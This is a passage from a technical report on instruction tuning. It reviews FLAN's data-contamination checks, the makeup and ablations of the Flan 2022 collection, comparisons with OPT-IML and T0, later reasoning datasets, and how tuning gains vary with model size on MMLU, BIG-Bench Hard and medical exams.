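ANLI is harder to judge, because only 14 of the 1,000 questions in its first round and 21 of the 1,000 in its second had no overlap with the pretraining data. The team found that at least 97% of the overlaps were in the premises, which come from Wikipedia, rather than in the hypotheses. A model trained on the Wikipedia paragraph still has to work out whether a newly written hypothesis follows from it, so the overlap probably didn't help much.

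The check for memorised text is much less convincing for some of the completion tasks. Wei and colleagues report that FLAN did slightly worse on the clean parts of ReCoRD (4.5% against 4.6%) and PIQA (23.3% against 23.7%). In the main results, however, FLAN averages 67.8% on ReCoRD and 80.9% on PIQA. They call such differences from the main results slight and attribute them to using a single template, but these differences are large. Even guessing would get about 50% on PIQA, which has two options per question. The team most likely scored text that FLAN wrote freely instead of having it choose between the options. If so, the check can't show whether memorised text affected the main scores on these two datasets. This matters less than it might, because FLAN made no real gain on either.

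Memorisation is also unlikely to explain FLAN's gains over LaMDA-PT, since both had the same pretraining. It could have affected the comparison with GPT-3, whose corpus was only about a fifth as large. The check covers only the pretraining corpus, so it would miss any test passages that appeared in the fine-tuning data from another cluster.

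## The 2022 Flan collection and its chain-of-thought data

To test FLAN on unseen types of task, Google trained a separate model for each cluster of tasks it left out of training. For Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, the researchers instead combined most of the public instruction datasets into one training mixture, added chain-of-thought examples, and tested the models on new tasks using benchmarks outside the mixture.

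### What went into the mixture

*Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of model designs, lists four parts in Flan-T5's training data:

- Muffin is the original FLAN data plus new datasets for dialogue and program synthesis, in which the model writes code to solve a stated problem.
- T0-SF is the T0 team's pool of prompted datasets, minus those that FLAN already had. "SF" stands for "sans Flan".
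- NIV2 is *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the much larger successor to Natural Instructions, which about forty researchers put together.
- CoT is a group of nine datasets in which each answer comes with a written explanation.

*The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) lists the nine chain-of-thought datasets in the Flan collection. They include GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer; and e-SNLI, which adds explanations to an inference dataset. Explanations like these are scarce because people have to write them, and most research on fine-tuning with reasoning at the time relied on the same nine datasets.

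The sources word their tasks very differently. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which describes a similar project at Meta, shows one question from COPA in several styles. The premise is that a terrorist set off a bomb, and the model must choose between "The bomb exploded" and "The bomb was deactivated". In FLAN's style, the prompt contains the question "What is the effect?" and the two options, and the correct answer is the whole sentence. In the *Super-NaturalInstructions* style, the prompt starts with a general definition of the task and the input format, and the correct answer is just "1".

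### Why the number of tasks varies

Kim and colleagues divide the usual figure of 1,836 tasks into nine chain-of-thought datasets and 1,827 tasks with direct answers. Longpre and colleagues count 1,556 tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, about 85% of the total. Their paper also gives a different total in one experiment, which goes up to "all 1873" tasks.

Other papers give different numbers because they define a task differently. Longpre and colleagues count the 62 datasets of the original FLAN as 62 tasks, while Iyer and colleagues count them as 70. *Orca* (2023), which reused the collection, counts 142 because it can make several tasks from one dataset. Kim and colleagues count each prompt applied to a dataset as a task, so a dataset with ten templates could count as ten tasks.

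Overlap makes the totals even harder to compare. SQuAD, a popular reading comprehension dataset, appears in almost all of the eight collections that Iyer and colleagues combined. They report 1,991 tasks, but the eight collections total 2,207 with duplicates included. Longpre and colleagues use the larger number when they compare the two projects, and by that count about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022. The reported number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how varied a collection is.

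### One question in four formats

FLAN's main version learned from instructions without solved examples, and its targets were answers without explanations. Flan 2022 includes prompts with and without solved examples, and targets with and without reasoning, which gives four formats.

*Orca* reproduces a question from the chain-of-thought data about which of two sentences is not logical. Sentence A is "people in the desert often look forward to flood", and sentence B has "rain" instead of "flood". In the table, Q is this question, and E is a similar one, invented for this report, about drying one's hair with a towel (sentence A) or a puddle (sentence B).

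| Format | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, answer only | Q | Sentence A |
| Few-shot, answer only | E, "Sentence B", Q | Sentence A |
| Zero-shot, with reasoning | Q and a request to reason step by step | Floods cause damage, so there is no reason to look forward to one. The answer is Sentence A. |
| Few-shot, with reasoning | E, "A puddle would make her hair wetter. The answer is Sentence B.", Q and the same request | Floods cause damage, so there is no reason to look forward to one. The answer is Sentence A. |

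The few-shot prompts contain two, three or five solved examples. Google's team also varied the layout by putting the instruction before or after the examples, changing the separators, and sometimes leaving out the list of possible answers. Longpre and colleagues believe this variety helped a lot, though they did not test it separately.

Training on reasoning uses the same loss as before, but the target is longer. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, training maximises:

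$$\log p_\theta(r,y\mid x)=\log p_\theta(r\mid x)+\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r)$$

Only the last term concerns the answer. In the desert example, the answer "Sentence A" makes up two of the target's 18 words, so the model mostly practises writing the explanation. The answer always follows a correct explanation in training, but in use it follows whatever the model has just written, including any mistakes.

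Longpre and colleagues found that training a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on a mix of prompts with solved examples (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot) improved its scores on both kinds. OpenAI had already mixed the two for InstructGPT, but Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off, especially for small models. Zero-shot scores rose clearly when as few as 5% of the training prompts were few-shot, and few-shot scores rose when at least 10% were zero-shot. The best results came from mixes with anywhere between 10% and 90% few-shot prompts, so the exact ratio doesn't seem to matter much.

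Iyer and colleagues had less success with OPT, Meta's family of pretrained models. When they put solved examples in about a third of the training prompts in one experiment, the average score fell from 56.0 to 53.8 on tests with five solved examples and from 44.7 to 43.8 on zero-shot tests. The model had become worse at giving answers in the required form. It had apparently overfitted to the blank lines between examples in training, since the problem was much smaller when the tests used different separators. Flan's varied separators may be one reason Google avoided this problem.

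### Turning tasks around

Input inversion swaps what the model receives and what it has to produce. Instead of answering a question, the model gets the answer and writes the question. FLAN's reversed templates, such as the one that asks for a negative film review, already did this, and so did some of the tasks in the T0 prompts and *Super-NaturalInstructions*. For Flan 2022, Google's team added inverted tasks to the parts that had none:

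- For dialogue, the model sees the latest turn and writes the conversation that led up to it.
- For program synthesis, it sees a piece of code and writes the problem that the code solves.
- For chain-of-thought data, each example has a question, an answer and an explanation. The team used every arrangement in which the model has to write at least one of the three.

Inversion makes new tasks from existing data with little extra work. In the desert example, one prompt could give the question and answer and ask for an explanation, and another could give only the explanation and ask for the question and answer. For simplicity, the team made three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones.

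### How much of each source

Someone also has to decide how often each source comes up in training. If the choice depended only on the number of examples, Iyer and colleagues calculate that 71% of OPT-IML's training examples would have come from *Super-NaturalInstructions* and only 5% from FLAN. The model would then have seen mostly one rather formal style of instruction. Both projects set the shares by hand:

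| Source | Flan 2022 | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN data (with added dialogue and code in Flan 2022) | 46% | 20% |
| T0 prompts | 28% | 45% |
| *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 25% | 25% |
| Everything else | about 1% | 10% |

The last 1% of Flan 2022 is presumably the chain-of-thought data. Iyer and colleagues independently settled on the same share for reasoning data after trying 1%, 2% and 4%. With reasoning data in the mixture, their model's score on two unseen reasoning datasets rose from 12.2 to 31.6 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text. Larger shares started to reduce the gains on some other tests.

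To choose how heavily to weight each data source in the Flan collection, Longpre and colleagues started with equal shares of six sources and left out one at a time. With all six, the model scored 47.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with questions from 57 subjects such as law and medicine. The score fell to 44.7% without the T0 prompts and to 45.7% without the FLAN data. Leaving out any other source lowered the score by half a point or less. Leaving out the chain-of-thought data had a much larger effect on a set of reasoning tests, lowering the average from 41.4% to 29.1%.

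The team used these results to narrow the options, then relied on their own judgement. In this experiment, the final weights did only slightly better than equal shares. MMLU rose from 47.3% to 48.1% and the average on familiar tasks from 64.9% to 66.4%, but the reasoning average fell from 41.4% to 40.1%. Iyer and colleagues faced a similar trade-off. Their chosen mixture did well on FLAN's and T0's tasks but scored 13.1 on five-shot reasoning, compared with 23.4 for the original proportions.

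Dialogue appeared to be the least useful source, since leaving it out lowered MMLU by only 0.2 points. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it can't measure how well a model holds a conversation. Iyer and colleagues found that adding 0.5% dialogue data lowered their zero-shot average from 46.0 to 44.8, mainly because the model became worse at tasks that require a one-word or fixed-format answer. They left dialogue out of the final version, which made sense for their benchmarks but would be a strange choice for building an assistant.

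### Removing one component at a time

Longpre and colleagues then tested four parts of the recipe by training the 3-billion-parameter T5 without each of them in turn. They used five measures:

- "Familiar" is the average on eight question-answering and inference datasets that are also in the training mixture.
- "Reasoning" is the average on five maths and commonsense datasets, with the model explaining its answers.
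- MMLU is the exam benchmark described above.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 difficult tasks on which the untuned PaLM did worse than the average person.
- "BBH, reasoning" is the same benchmark with the model explaining its answers.

Each table cell gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score. The last three rows are for the same T5 model trained on earlier collections.

| Training data | Familiar | Reasoning | MMLU | BBH | BBH, reasoning |
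|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| without chain of thought | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
| without balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
| without few-shot templates | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 18.6 / 23.3 |
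| Flan 2021 | 68.4 / 56.3 | 24.6 / 22.7 | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 | 26.0 / 26.9 |
| T0 prompts | 70.5 / 62.8 | 25.6 / 25.6 | 46.1 / 34.1 | 26.0 / 30.8 | 23.4 / 26.1 |
| *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 50.3 / 42.2 | 13.8 / 14.3 | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 | 8.0 / 12.5 |

Although the chain-of-thought data is a small part of the mixture, removing it lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard with reasoning from 33.9% to 18.2% zero-shot and from 35.2% to 12.0% few-shot. But the model trained on Flan 2021, which also has no chain-of-thought data, scored 26.0% zero-shot. The 2022 recipe is therefore only about 8 points better than the 2021 data on this test, and the drop of almost 16 points overstates what reasoning data adds. Removing any one of the four components left the model below the Flan 2021 version, so their contributions evidently don't simply add up.

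BIG-Bench Hard is also a better test of reasoning on new tasks than the "Reasoning" column, because three of that column's five datasets overlap with the chain-of-thought training data. Two of them, GSM8K and StrategyQA, are among the nine training datasets. Another of the nine, ECQA, adds explanations to questions from the third, CommonsenseQA.

Removing input inversion did not change the zero-shot score on familiar tasks, but it lowered the MMLU score from 50.3% to 41.7%. This drop is hard to explain if the team removed only the inversions they had added for dialogue, code and chain-of-thought data. In the earlier experiment, leaving out any one of those three sources entirely had lowered MMLU by no more than half a point. The drop would make more sense if the team had also removed the inverted tasks that came with the older collections.

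Removing the balancing lowered every score in the table. The zero-shot MMLU score fell by almost 5 points, while equal and chosen weights differed by 0.8 in the other experiment. Equal weights are already a kind of balancing, so the unbalanced model here may have been trained on datasets weighted by size instead.

Few-shot scores fell without the few-shot templates, from 52.4% to 38.7% on MMLU, for example. Zero-shot MMLU also fell, by 3 points, but the zero-shot reasoning average rose from 35.8% to 38.9%, and zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard rose from 26.2% to 27.6%. These gains don't fit the original abstract's claim that mixing formats gives stronger performance in all settings. Longpre and colleagues changed this to "equivalent or stronger" in the ICML version. Even that is generous, since the reasoning average was 3 points lower with mixed formats, although the table gives no error ranges and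 the difference could be partly chance.

The table also leaves some doubt about whether reasoning helps a model of this size. With solved examples, the full Flan model did better on BIG-Bench Hard when it answered directly (39.3%) than when it explained its answers (35.2%). Without examples, it did better when it explained its answers (33.9%) than when it answered directly (26.2%). Kim and colleagues later tested the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 without examples and got 37.1% for direct answers and 34.1% with reasoning. The two papers' reasoning scores without examples are almost the same, but their direct scores are about 11 points apart.

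The difference may come from the scoring. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, Kim and colleagues used rank classification, so the model could not lose points for answering in the wrong form. If Longpre and colleagues scored text that the model wrote freely, some of its errors may have been in the form of the answer rather than its content. Kim and colleagues also report that small models, including Flan-T5, often wrote no explanation when asked to think step by step, so they had to force the models to write at least eight tokens before answering. The chain-of-thought data clearly kept the small model from doing very badly when it had to reason, but there is little sign that reasoning made it more accurate than answering directly.

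### Comparison with the other collections

The rows for Flan 2021, the T0 prompts and *Super-NaturalInstructions* allow a fair comparison of the data, because all the models started from the same version of T5. Flan 2022 outscored them on every measure except zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, where it scored 1.9 points lower than Flan 2021.

Some of Flan 2022's lead over other collections comes from its prompt formats. It beat the next best collection on MMLU by 17.6 points when the prompt contained solved examples, but by only 4.2 points when it didn't. The T0 prompts and Flan 2021 data were mainly for zero-shot use, and the models trained on them did worse on MMLU when given examples. A model trained on Flan 2022 without the few-shot templates scored 47.3% on zero-shot MMLU, just over a point more than the model trained on the T0 prompts. Having many more tasks doesn't by itself seem to have helped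 much on this test.

MMLU is also not quite as new to these models as the held-out clusters were to FLAN. Longpre and colleagues removed MMLU's own questions from the *Super-NaturalInstructions* part of the training data, but the mixture still contained multiple-choice science questions from ARC and from middle-school exams. MMLU therefore tests whether models already trained on exam questions can answer new ones on more subjects.

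Kim and colleagues independently tested the public 3-billion-parameter versions of Flan-T5, T0 and Tk-Instruct. Tk-Instruct is a T5 model that the *Super-NaturalInstructions* team trained on their own data. All three started from a T5 model with extra training in continuing text. On zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard with direct answers, Flan-T5 scored 37.1%, Tk-Instruct 29.9% and T0 27.5%. Flan therefore led in this test too, and the *Super-NaturalInstructions* data did slightly better than T0's. The score of 10.4% in Google's comparison probably reflects the test prompts or the scoring more than the quality of the *Super-NaturalInstructions* data.

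The comparison with OPT-IML doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the base models also differ. Iyer and colleagues report that, given five solved examples, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 54.9% on MMLU and the largest OPT-IML model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 47.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, Flan-T5 scored 45.3% and OPT-IML scored 35.7%. Their scores were nearly equal on RAFT, a set of practical text classification tasks, at 79.5% and 79.3%.

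Before instruction tuning, the large OPT model scored 34.2% on MMLU, while T5 scored 25.9%, about what guessing would get. An untuned T5's score isn't a good measure of what the model knows, because T5 was pretrained to fill in missing text. These scores are therefore weak evidence that Google's data was much better. Iyer and colleagues point out that T5 trained on about a trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion. They also cite evidence that models with T5's design improve more from fine-tuning than decoder-only models of a similar size.

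The recipes also differ. Iyer and colleagues removed templates that turned a task into a different one, such as writing a question instead of answering it, so that they could sort tasks cleanly into categories. Longpre and colleagues list this technique, input inversion, among OPT-IML's methods, apparently by mistake. Iyer and colleagues also left out few-shot training, although it had improved their scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard by 2 to 3 points. Longpre and colleagues think that templates and mixed prompt formats are the most likely differences in the tuning itself, since the tasks are so similar. That seems plausible given the ablations, but neither team trained the same base model on both collections.

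The 2022 tuning also helped people who wanted a model for only one task. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on individual datasets and found that Flan-T5 learned faster and usually ended up more accurate. On some tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 without further training did better than T5 fine-tuned on the task.

### Flan-U-PaLM and its MMLU score

Google's best MMLU result from this work came from Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that combined instruction tuning with a short extra stage of pretraining called UL2R. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes this stage. PaLM had learned only to predict the next token, and UL2R also trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, as T5 had done. The team called the result U-PaLM, then applied the Flan recipe to it. For PaLM, instruction tuning took only 0.2% as much computing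 as pretraining.

Flan-U-PaLM scored 75.4% on MMLU, using chain of thought and a method called self-consistency. The model writes several chains of reasoning for the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and the final answer is the one that comes up most often. If the $k$ chains end in answers $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the prediction is:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

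The sum counts the chains that end in the answer $a$. For example, if five chains end in B, C, B, B and D, the final answer is B.

The 75.4% therefore reflects extra pretraining and several attempts per question as well as the Flan data. In *OPT-IML*, from December 2022, Iyer and colleagues list 71.3% for PaLM and 73.5% for Flan-PaLM, both with five solved examples. Wei and Tay had described 75.4% as the best result so far in November 2022. The *OPT-IML* table has 77.4% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, so the record is doubtful unless that figure is wrong or comes from a different test set-up.

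A score of 75.4% on MMLU is now far below the best. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, which is above the estimated 89.8% for human experts. With so many models above 90%, MMLU no longer separates the strongest ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 don't report an MMLU score. Harder tests have replaced it, including MMLU-Pro, which has more questions that require reasoning, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026).

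### Reasoning data after Flan

The chain-of-thought part of Flan 2022 was small, and its human-written explanations were often only a sentence or two long. Later researchers made larger datasets with longer, model-written explanations, at first by building on the Flan data.

Kim and colleagues thought that nine reasoning datasets among more than 1,800 tasks were too few to teach small models to reason. They used Codex, an OpenAI model, to write 1.84 million explanations for 1,060 tasks, most of them from the Flan collection. They gave Codex both the question and the correct answer, so it only had to justify the answer, and they filtered out poor explanations. They then trained Flan-T5 further on this data. When the models reasoned before answering, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 34.1% to 38.4%, and the 11-billion-parameter model's rose from 38.6% to 42.2%.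 The smaller model now scored higher with reasoning than when it answered directly, though its direct score had fallen by a point.

The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of explanations. A model trained on 10,000 explanations spread over the 1,060 tasks did better on BIG-Bench Hard than one trained on 180,000 explanations from the original nine datasets. This suggests that Flan's reasoning data was too narrow, and that adding more examples from the same datasets would not have helped much.

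*Orca* kept Flan's questions but replaced the answers. ChatGPT answered 5 million prompts from the collection, and GPT-4 answered 1 million of them. The researchers also added instructions, such as a request to explain the answer as if to a five-year-old. In the desert example, the original human explanation said in one sentence that floods cause damage. GPT-4 went through both sentences in turn and explained why rain would be welcome in a desert and a flood would not. The researchers used these answers to train a model with 13 billion parameters. Flan's questions were evidently still useful a year later, even to people who wanted much fuller answers.

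More recent reasoning data is even longer and usually comes from a stronger model. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a common approach in which researchers use supervised fine-tuning to train a smaller model on reasoning written by a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. They typically cut these texts off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, whereas the original FLAN limited targets to 256 tokens.

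With explanations this long, the number of different examples can matter surprisingly little. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model 128 times over on the same 400 examples. They compared it with the same model trained once on 51,200 examples, an equal amount of training. The model trained on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition maths and hard science questions. The researchers do not know why memorising a small set should help with new problems. Their result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding, because repeating examples is different from adding new kinds of task, but both give reason to doubt that having more examples is better in itself.

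Results also depend on which model wrote the reasoning. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 with training on reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The DeepSeek data gave a lower training loss, which normally means the model learned the data better, but the model trained on it did worse on new problems. It tended to start one line of thought after another without finishing. Removing the training examples that branched most often improved the average on five benchmarks by 3.6%.

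Supervised training on reasoning is now a standard step in building reasoning models, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it a crucial foundation for them. Developers often follow it with other kinds of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models that were first fine-tuned on a mixture of short and long chains of thought, much as Flan mixed direct answers with explanations, then trained with reinforcement learning, and finally with a form of preference learning. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, gave long, repetitive answers that sometimes never ended. The developers got better results by training it to match a larger model's probabilities for each token, rather than only to reproduce the recorded answer.

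## What happened as models and task counts grew

The Flan Collection experiments mostly used T5 models with 3 billion parameters. Google's researchers also varied model size and the number of training tasks. The earliest of these experiments suggested that instruction tuning made small models worse.

### Five model sizes in 2021

Wei and colleagues tuned LaMDA-PT models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They held out the inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning clusters for testing, and trained on about 40 datasets from seven others. They also left out of training the two clusters that seemed too similar to the test tasks.

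Instruction tuning substantially raised the average zero-shot score of the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on types of task held out from tuning. It lowered the score of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models may get worse at new tasks because learning the 40 training tasks uses all their capacity. In their explanation, large models also use some capacity on the training tasks, but they learn to follow instructions and have enough capacity left to apply that skill to new tasks.

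The team offers this only as a potential explanation. It used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps for every model, so another possibility is that these settings didn't suit the small ones. The experiment also had no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so tuning could have started to help anywhere in that range.

### Small models that did improve

A month later, Webson and colleagues found that the same general method improved T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on held-out tasks, contrary to FLAN's result. They called the difference surprising.

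Flan-T5 extended this to much smaller models. *Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (2023) lists MMLU scores of 35.9% for a Flan-T5 with 223 million parameters and 45.1% for one with 750 million. Random guessing would score 25%, which is roughly what a much larger T5 scores before tuning. The paper also lists T0++, a version of T0 with 11 billion parameters and extra training datasets, at 35.6%, so a good recipe could evidently make up for a large difference in size.

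These are all T5 models, however, and FLAN was decoder-only. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM is a closer comparison because it is also decoder-only and is the same size as the largest LaMDA-PT model that tuning had made worse. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) found that this Flan-PaLM beat the untuned PaLM on all three of their multiple-choice medical tests, almost doubling PaLM's score on one of them.

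### What changed between the experiments

Webson and colleagues propose two explanations for T0's success. One is that T5 has a separate encoder for the input and learned to fill in missing text during pretraining. The other is that their prompts were more varied. One prompt, for example, is written as a message from a website administrator who wants to know whether two posts ask the same thing and can be merged.

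There is good evidence that pretraining matters. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, pretrained several kinds of model on 168 billion tokens each, then tuned them on T0's data. Before tuning, the ordinary decoder-only model did best. It scored 44.2% on 31 datasets, compared with 39.9% for an encoder-decoder model like T5 that had also learned to continue text. After tuning, the best model was an encoder-decoder that had learned to fill in gaps.

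The encoder-decoder had 11 billion parameters and the decoder 4.8 billion, but they needed about the same amount of computing because an encoder-decoder uses only part of its network on each token. Measured by computing, T0 was therefore even smaller than its parameter count suggests.

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the decoder-only model. They took one trained to predict the next token and pretrained it on 51 billion more tokens, this time having it fill in gaps and read the input in both directions. After instruction tuning, it did much better than a model that had continued next-token prediction for another 51 billion tokens. Letting the ordinary model read in both directions only during instruction tuning made no meaningful difference, so the gain seems to have come from the change in pretraining.

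This makes it easier to see why T0 did so well for its size. It doesn't explain why tuning would make an 8-billion-parameter decoder worse than it was before, or why the same thing didn't happen to Flan-PaLM. The results for small models look like this:

| Model | 2021 FLAN data | Flan 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, 8 billion parameters | Worse after tuning | Better after tuning |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | Better after tuning | Better after tuning |

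The bottom-left entry is based on the 41.4% that Longpre and colleagues report on zero-shot MMLU for a T5 trained on the 2021 data, which is well above guessing. Since the old data could improve a small T5 and the new data could improve a small decoder, neither a T5-style design nor 1,800 tasks seems strictly necessary for a small model to improve.

The decoder results come from different tests, though. Wei and colleagues tested their small models zero-shot on task clusters held out entirely from training. Singhal and colleagues put three or five solved examples in the prompt, and Flan-PaLM had already been trained on prompts of that kind from the Flan 2022 collection. Such training greatly improved T5's few-shot scores, so the mix of prompt formats may account for much of Flan-PaLM's gain at 8 billion parameters. A direct test would tune the same small decoder separately on each collection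 and compare the two versions on the same questions.

The amount of tuning also differed, though Webson and colleagues don't list this. FLAN's run used about 246 million tokens. Wang and colleagues followed T0's procedure and used 13 billion, roughly 50 times as many. If learning the training tasks simply used up a small model's capacity, this much extra tuning should have made performance on new tasks worse.

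### The 8-billion threshold and emergent abilities

FLAN's result became part of a wider debate about whether some abilities appear only in large models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They also call a training method emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough. They list instruction tuning as emerging at 68 billion parameters, citing FLAN.

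The same paper gives reasons not to treat that number as fixed. It cites T0, which has 11 billion parameters, and a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. Better data, training or design can produce an ability in smaller models, so the threshold partly reflects what researchers knew how to do in 2021.

Another objection to claims of emergence is that a strict score can hide gradual progress, because a model that gets closer to the right answer still scores zero until it gets there. *Emergent Abilities* reports that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose accuracy was near chance. The paper considers this explanation incomplete, because some jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. The explanation fits FLAN's result even less well, since a strict score could hide a small improvement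 but wouldn't normally turn it into a decline.

*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) still repeats the 2021 finding that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer don't show the gain. This accurately describes one experiment, but as a general claim it was already wrong in 2021, when T0 came out.

### Medical exam questions at three sizes

Singhal and colleagues provide the clearest published comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM at different sizes. They used three medical datasets:

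- MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with four options in this version.
- MedMCQA has four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams.
- PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a research paper and asks a question about it, to which the answer is yes, no or maybe.

The prompts contained five solved examples for MedQA and MedMCQA and three for PubMedQA. The last column of the table, calculated from the scores, shows the net share of PaLM's errors that the tuning removed.

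| Dataset | Parameters | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 8 billion | 25.7% | 35.4% | 9.7 | 13% |
| MedQA | 62 billion | 40.9% | 46.1% | 5.2 | 9% |
| MedQA | 540 billion | 58.9% | 60.3% | 1.4 | 3% |
| MedMCQA | 8 billion | 26.7% | 34.5% | 7.8 | 11% |
| MedMCQA | 62 billion | 43.4% | 46.2% | 2.8 | 5% |
| MedMCQA | 540 billion | 54.5% | 56.5% | 2.0 | 4% |
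| PubMedQA | 8 billion | 34.0% | 67.6% | 33.6 | 51% |
| PubMedQA | 62 billion | 57.8% | 77.2% | 19.4 | 46% |
| PubMedQA | 540 billion | 55.0% | 79.0% | 24.0 | 53% |

On MedQA, the gain from instruction tuning shrinks steadily as the model grows, the reverse of what Wei and colleagues had found in 2021. The smallest PaLM scored close to chance before tuning and well above it afterward. The largest gained 1.4 points, or about 18 of the 1,273 test questions, and some of that gain could be luck. Larger models have fewer errors left to fix, but that explains only part of the decline, because tuning also removes a smaller share of their errors.

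On PubMedQA, by contrast, instruction tuning removed about half of the errors at every model size. The gain in points was larger at 540 billion parameters than at 62 billion, and the untuned model did not improve between those two sizes. Flan-PaLM's 79.0% may be near the limit of what this test can measure, because a single human annotator scores 78.0%.

The tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 540-billion-parameter model by more than 12 points on PubMedQA but trailed it by more than 23 on MedQA. A likely reason is that MedQA requires a model to recall a lot of medicine, and a short period of tuning on general tasks can't supply much of that. PubMedQA includes the abstract in the prompt, so the model mainly has to read it and give one of three answers, which is close to the reading comprehension and inference tasks in the Flan data.

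Flan-PaLM's much-quoted MedQA score is 67.6%, over 17 points above the previous record of 50.3%. Instruction tuning accounts for only 1.4 points of that lead. The untuned PaLM was already 8.6 points above the old record, and the remaining 7.3 points came from self-consistency with 11 chains of reasoning. A single chain of thought gave no improvement on MedQA. On PubMedQA, self-consistency lowered the score from 79.0% to 75.2%.

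Low agreement between the chains helped identify answers that were more likely to be wrong. When Singhal and colleagues generated 41 chains per question and withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%.

### PaLM on Google's own benchmarks

Wei and Tay report a broader test of PaLM at the same three sizes, with scores averaged over four benchmarks of unseen tasks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, TyDiQA (questions in several languages) and MGSM (school maths problems in several languages). The average rose with both model size and the number of training tasks. The best results came from the 540-billion-parameter model trained on all 1,800 or so tasks.

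The *Emergent Abilities* paper puts that model's pretraining at about $2.5\times10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, so the tuning, at 0.2% of that, took roughly $5\times10^{21}$. This is less than the $7\times10^{21}$ used to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT. It is a lot of computing, but very little for a company that already has the large model.

Training a bigger model is the other way to raise scores. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM took almost nine times as much pretraining compute as the 62-billion one. The extra compute was well justified on MedQA, where the larger model scored 18 points higher, while instruction tuning the 62-billion model added 5. On PubMedQA, the larger model was no better, and tuning added 19 points. Instruction tuning takes little compute and improves how a model uses the knowledge it has, but it is a poor substitute for size when the model lacks that knowledge.

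### Few-shot scores and zero-shot steerability

The medical results can't show directly whether tuning made PaLM better at following instructions without examples, because every prompt contained solved examples, which show even an untuned model what to do. The small gain on MedQA at 540 billion parameters therefore doesn't rule out a large improvement for someone who just types a question.

FLAN's translation scores show how large the difference can be. These are averages over the six translation tests, in BLEU:

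| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT | 10.0 | 31.7 |
| FLAN | 31.0 | 33.0 |

In Wei and colleagues' translation tests, instruction tuning raised scores by 21 BLEU when the prompt contained no examples (zero-shot), but by only 1.3 when it contained some (few-shot). If they had tested only with examples, they might have concluded that tuning hardly mattered. The gap between a model's few-shot and zero-shot scores is a better guide to steerability than either score alone. Tuning cut that gap from almost 22 points to 2.

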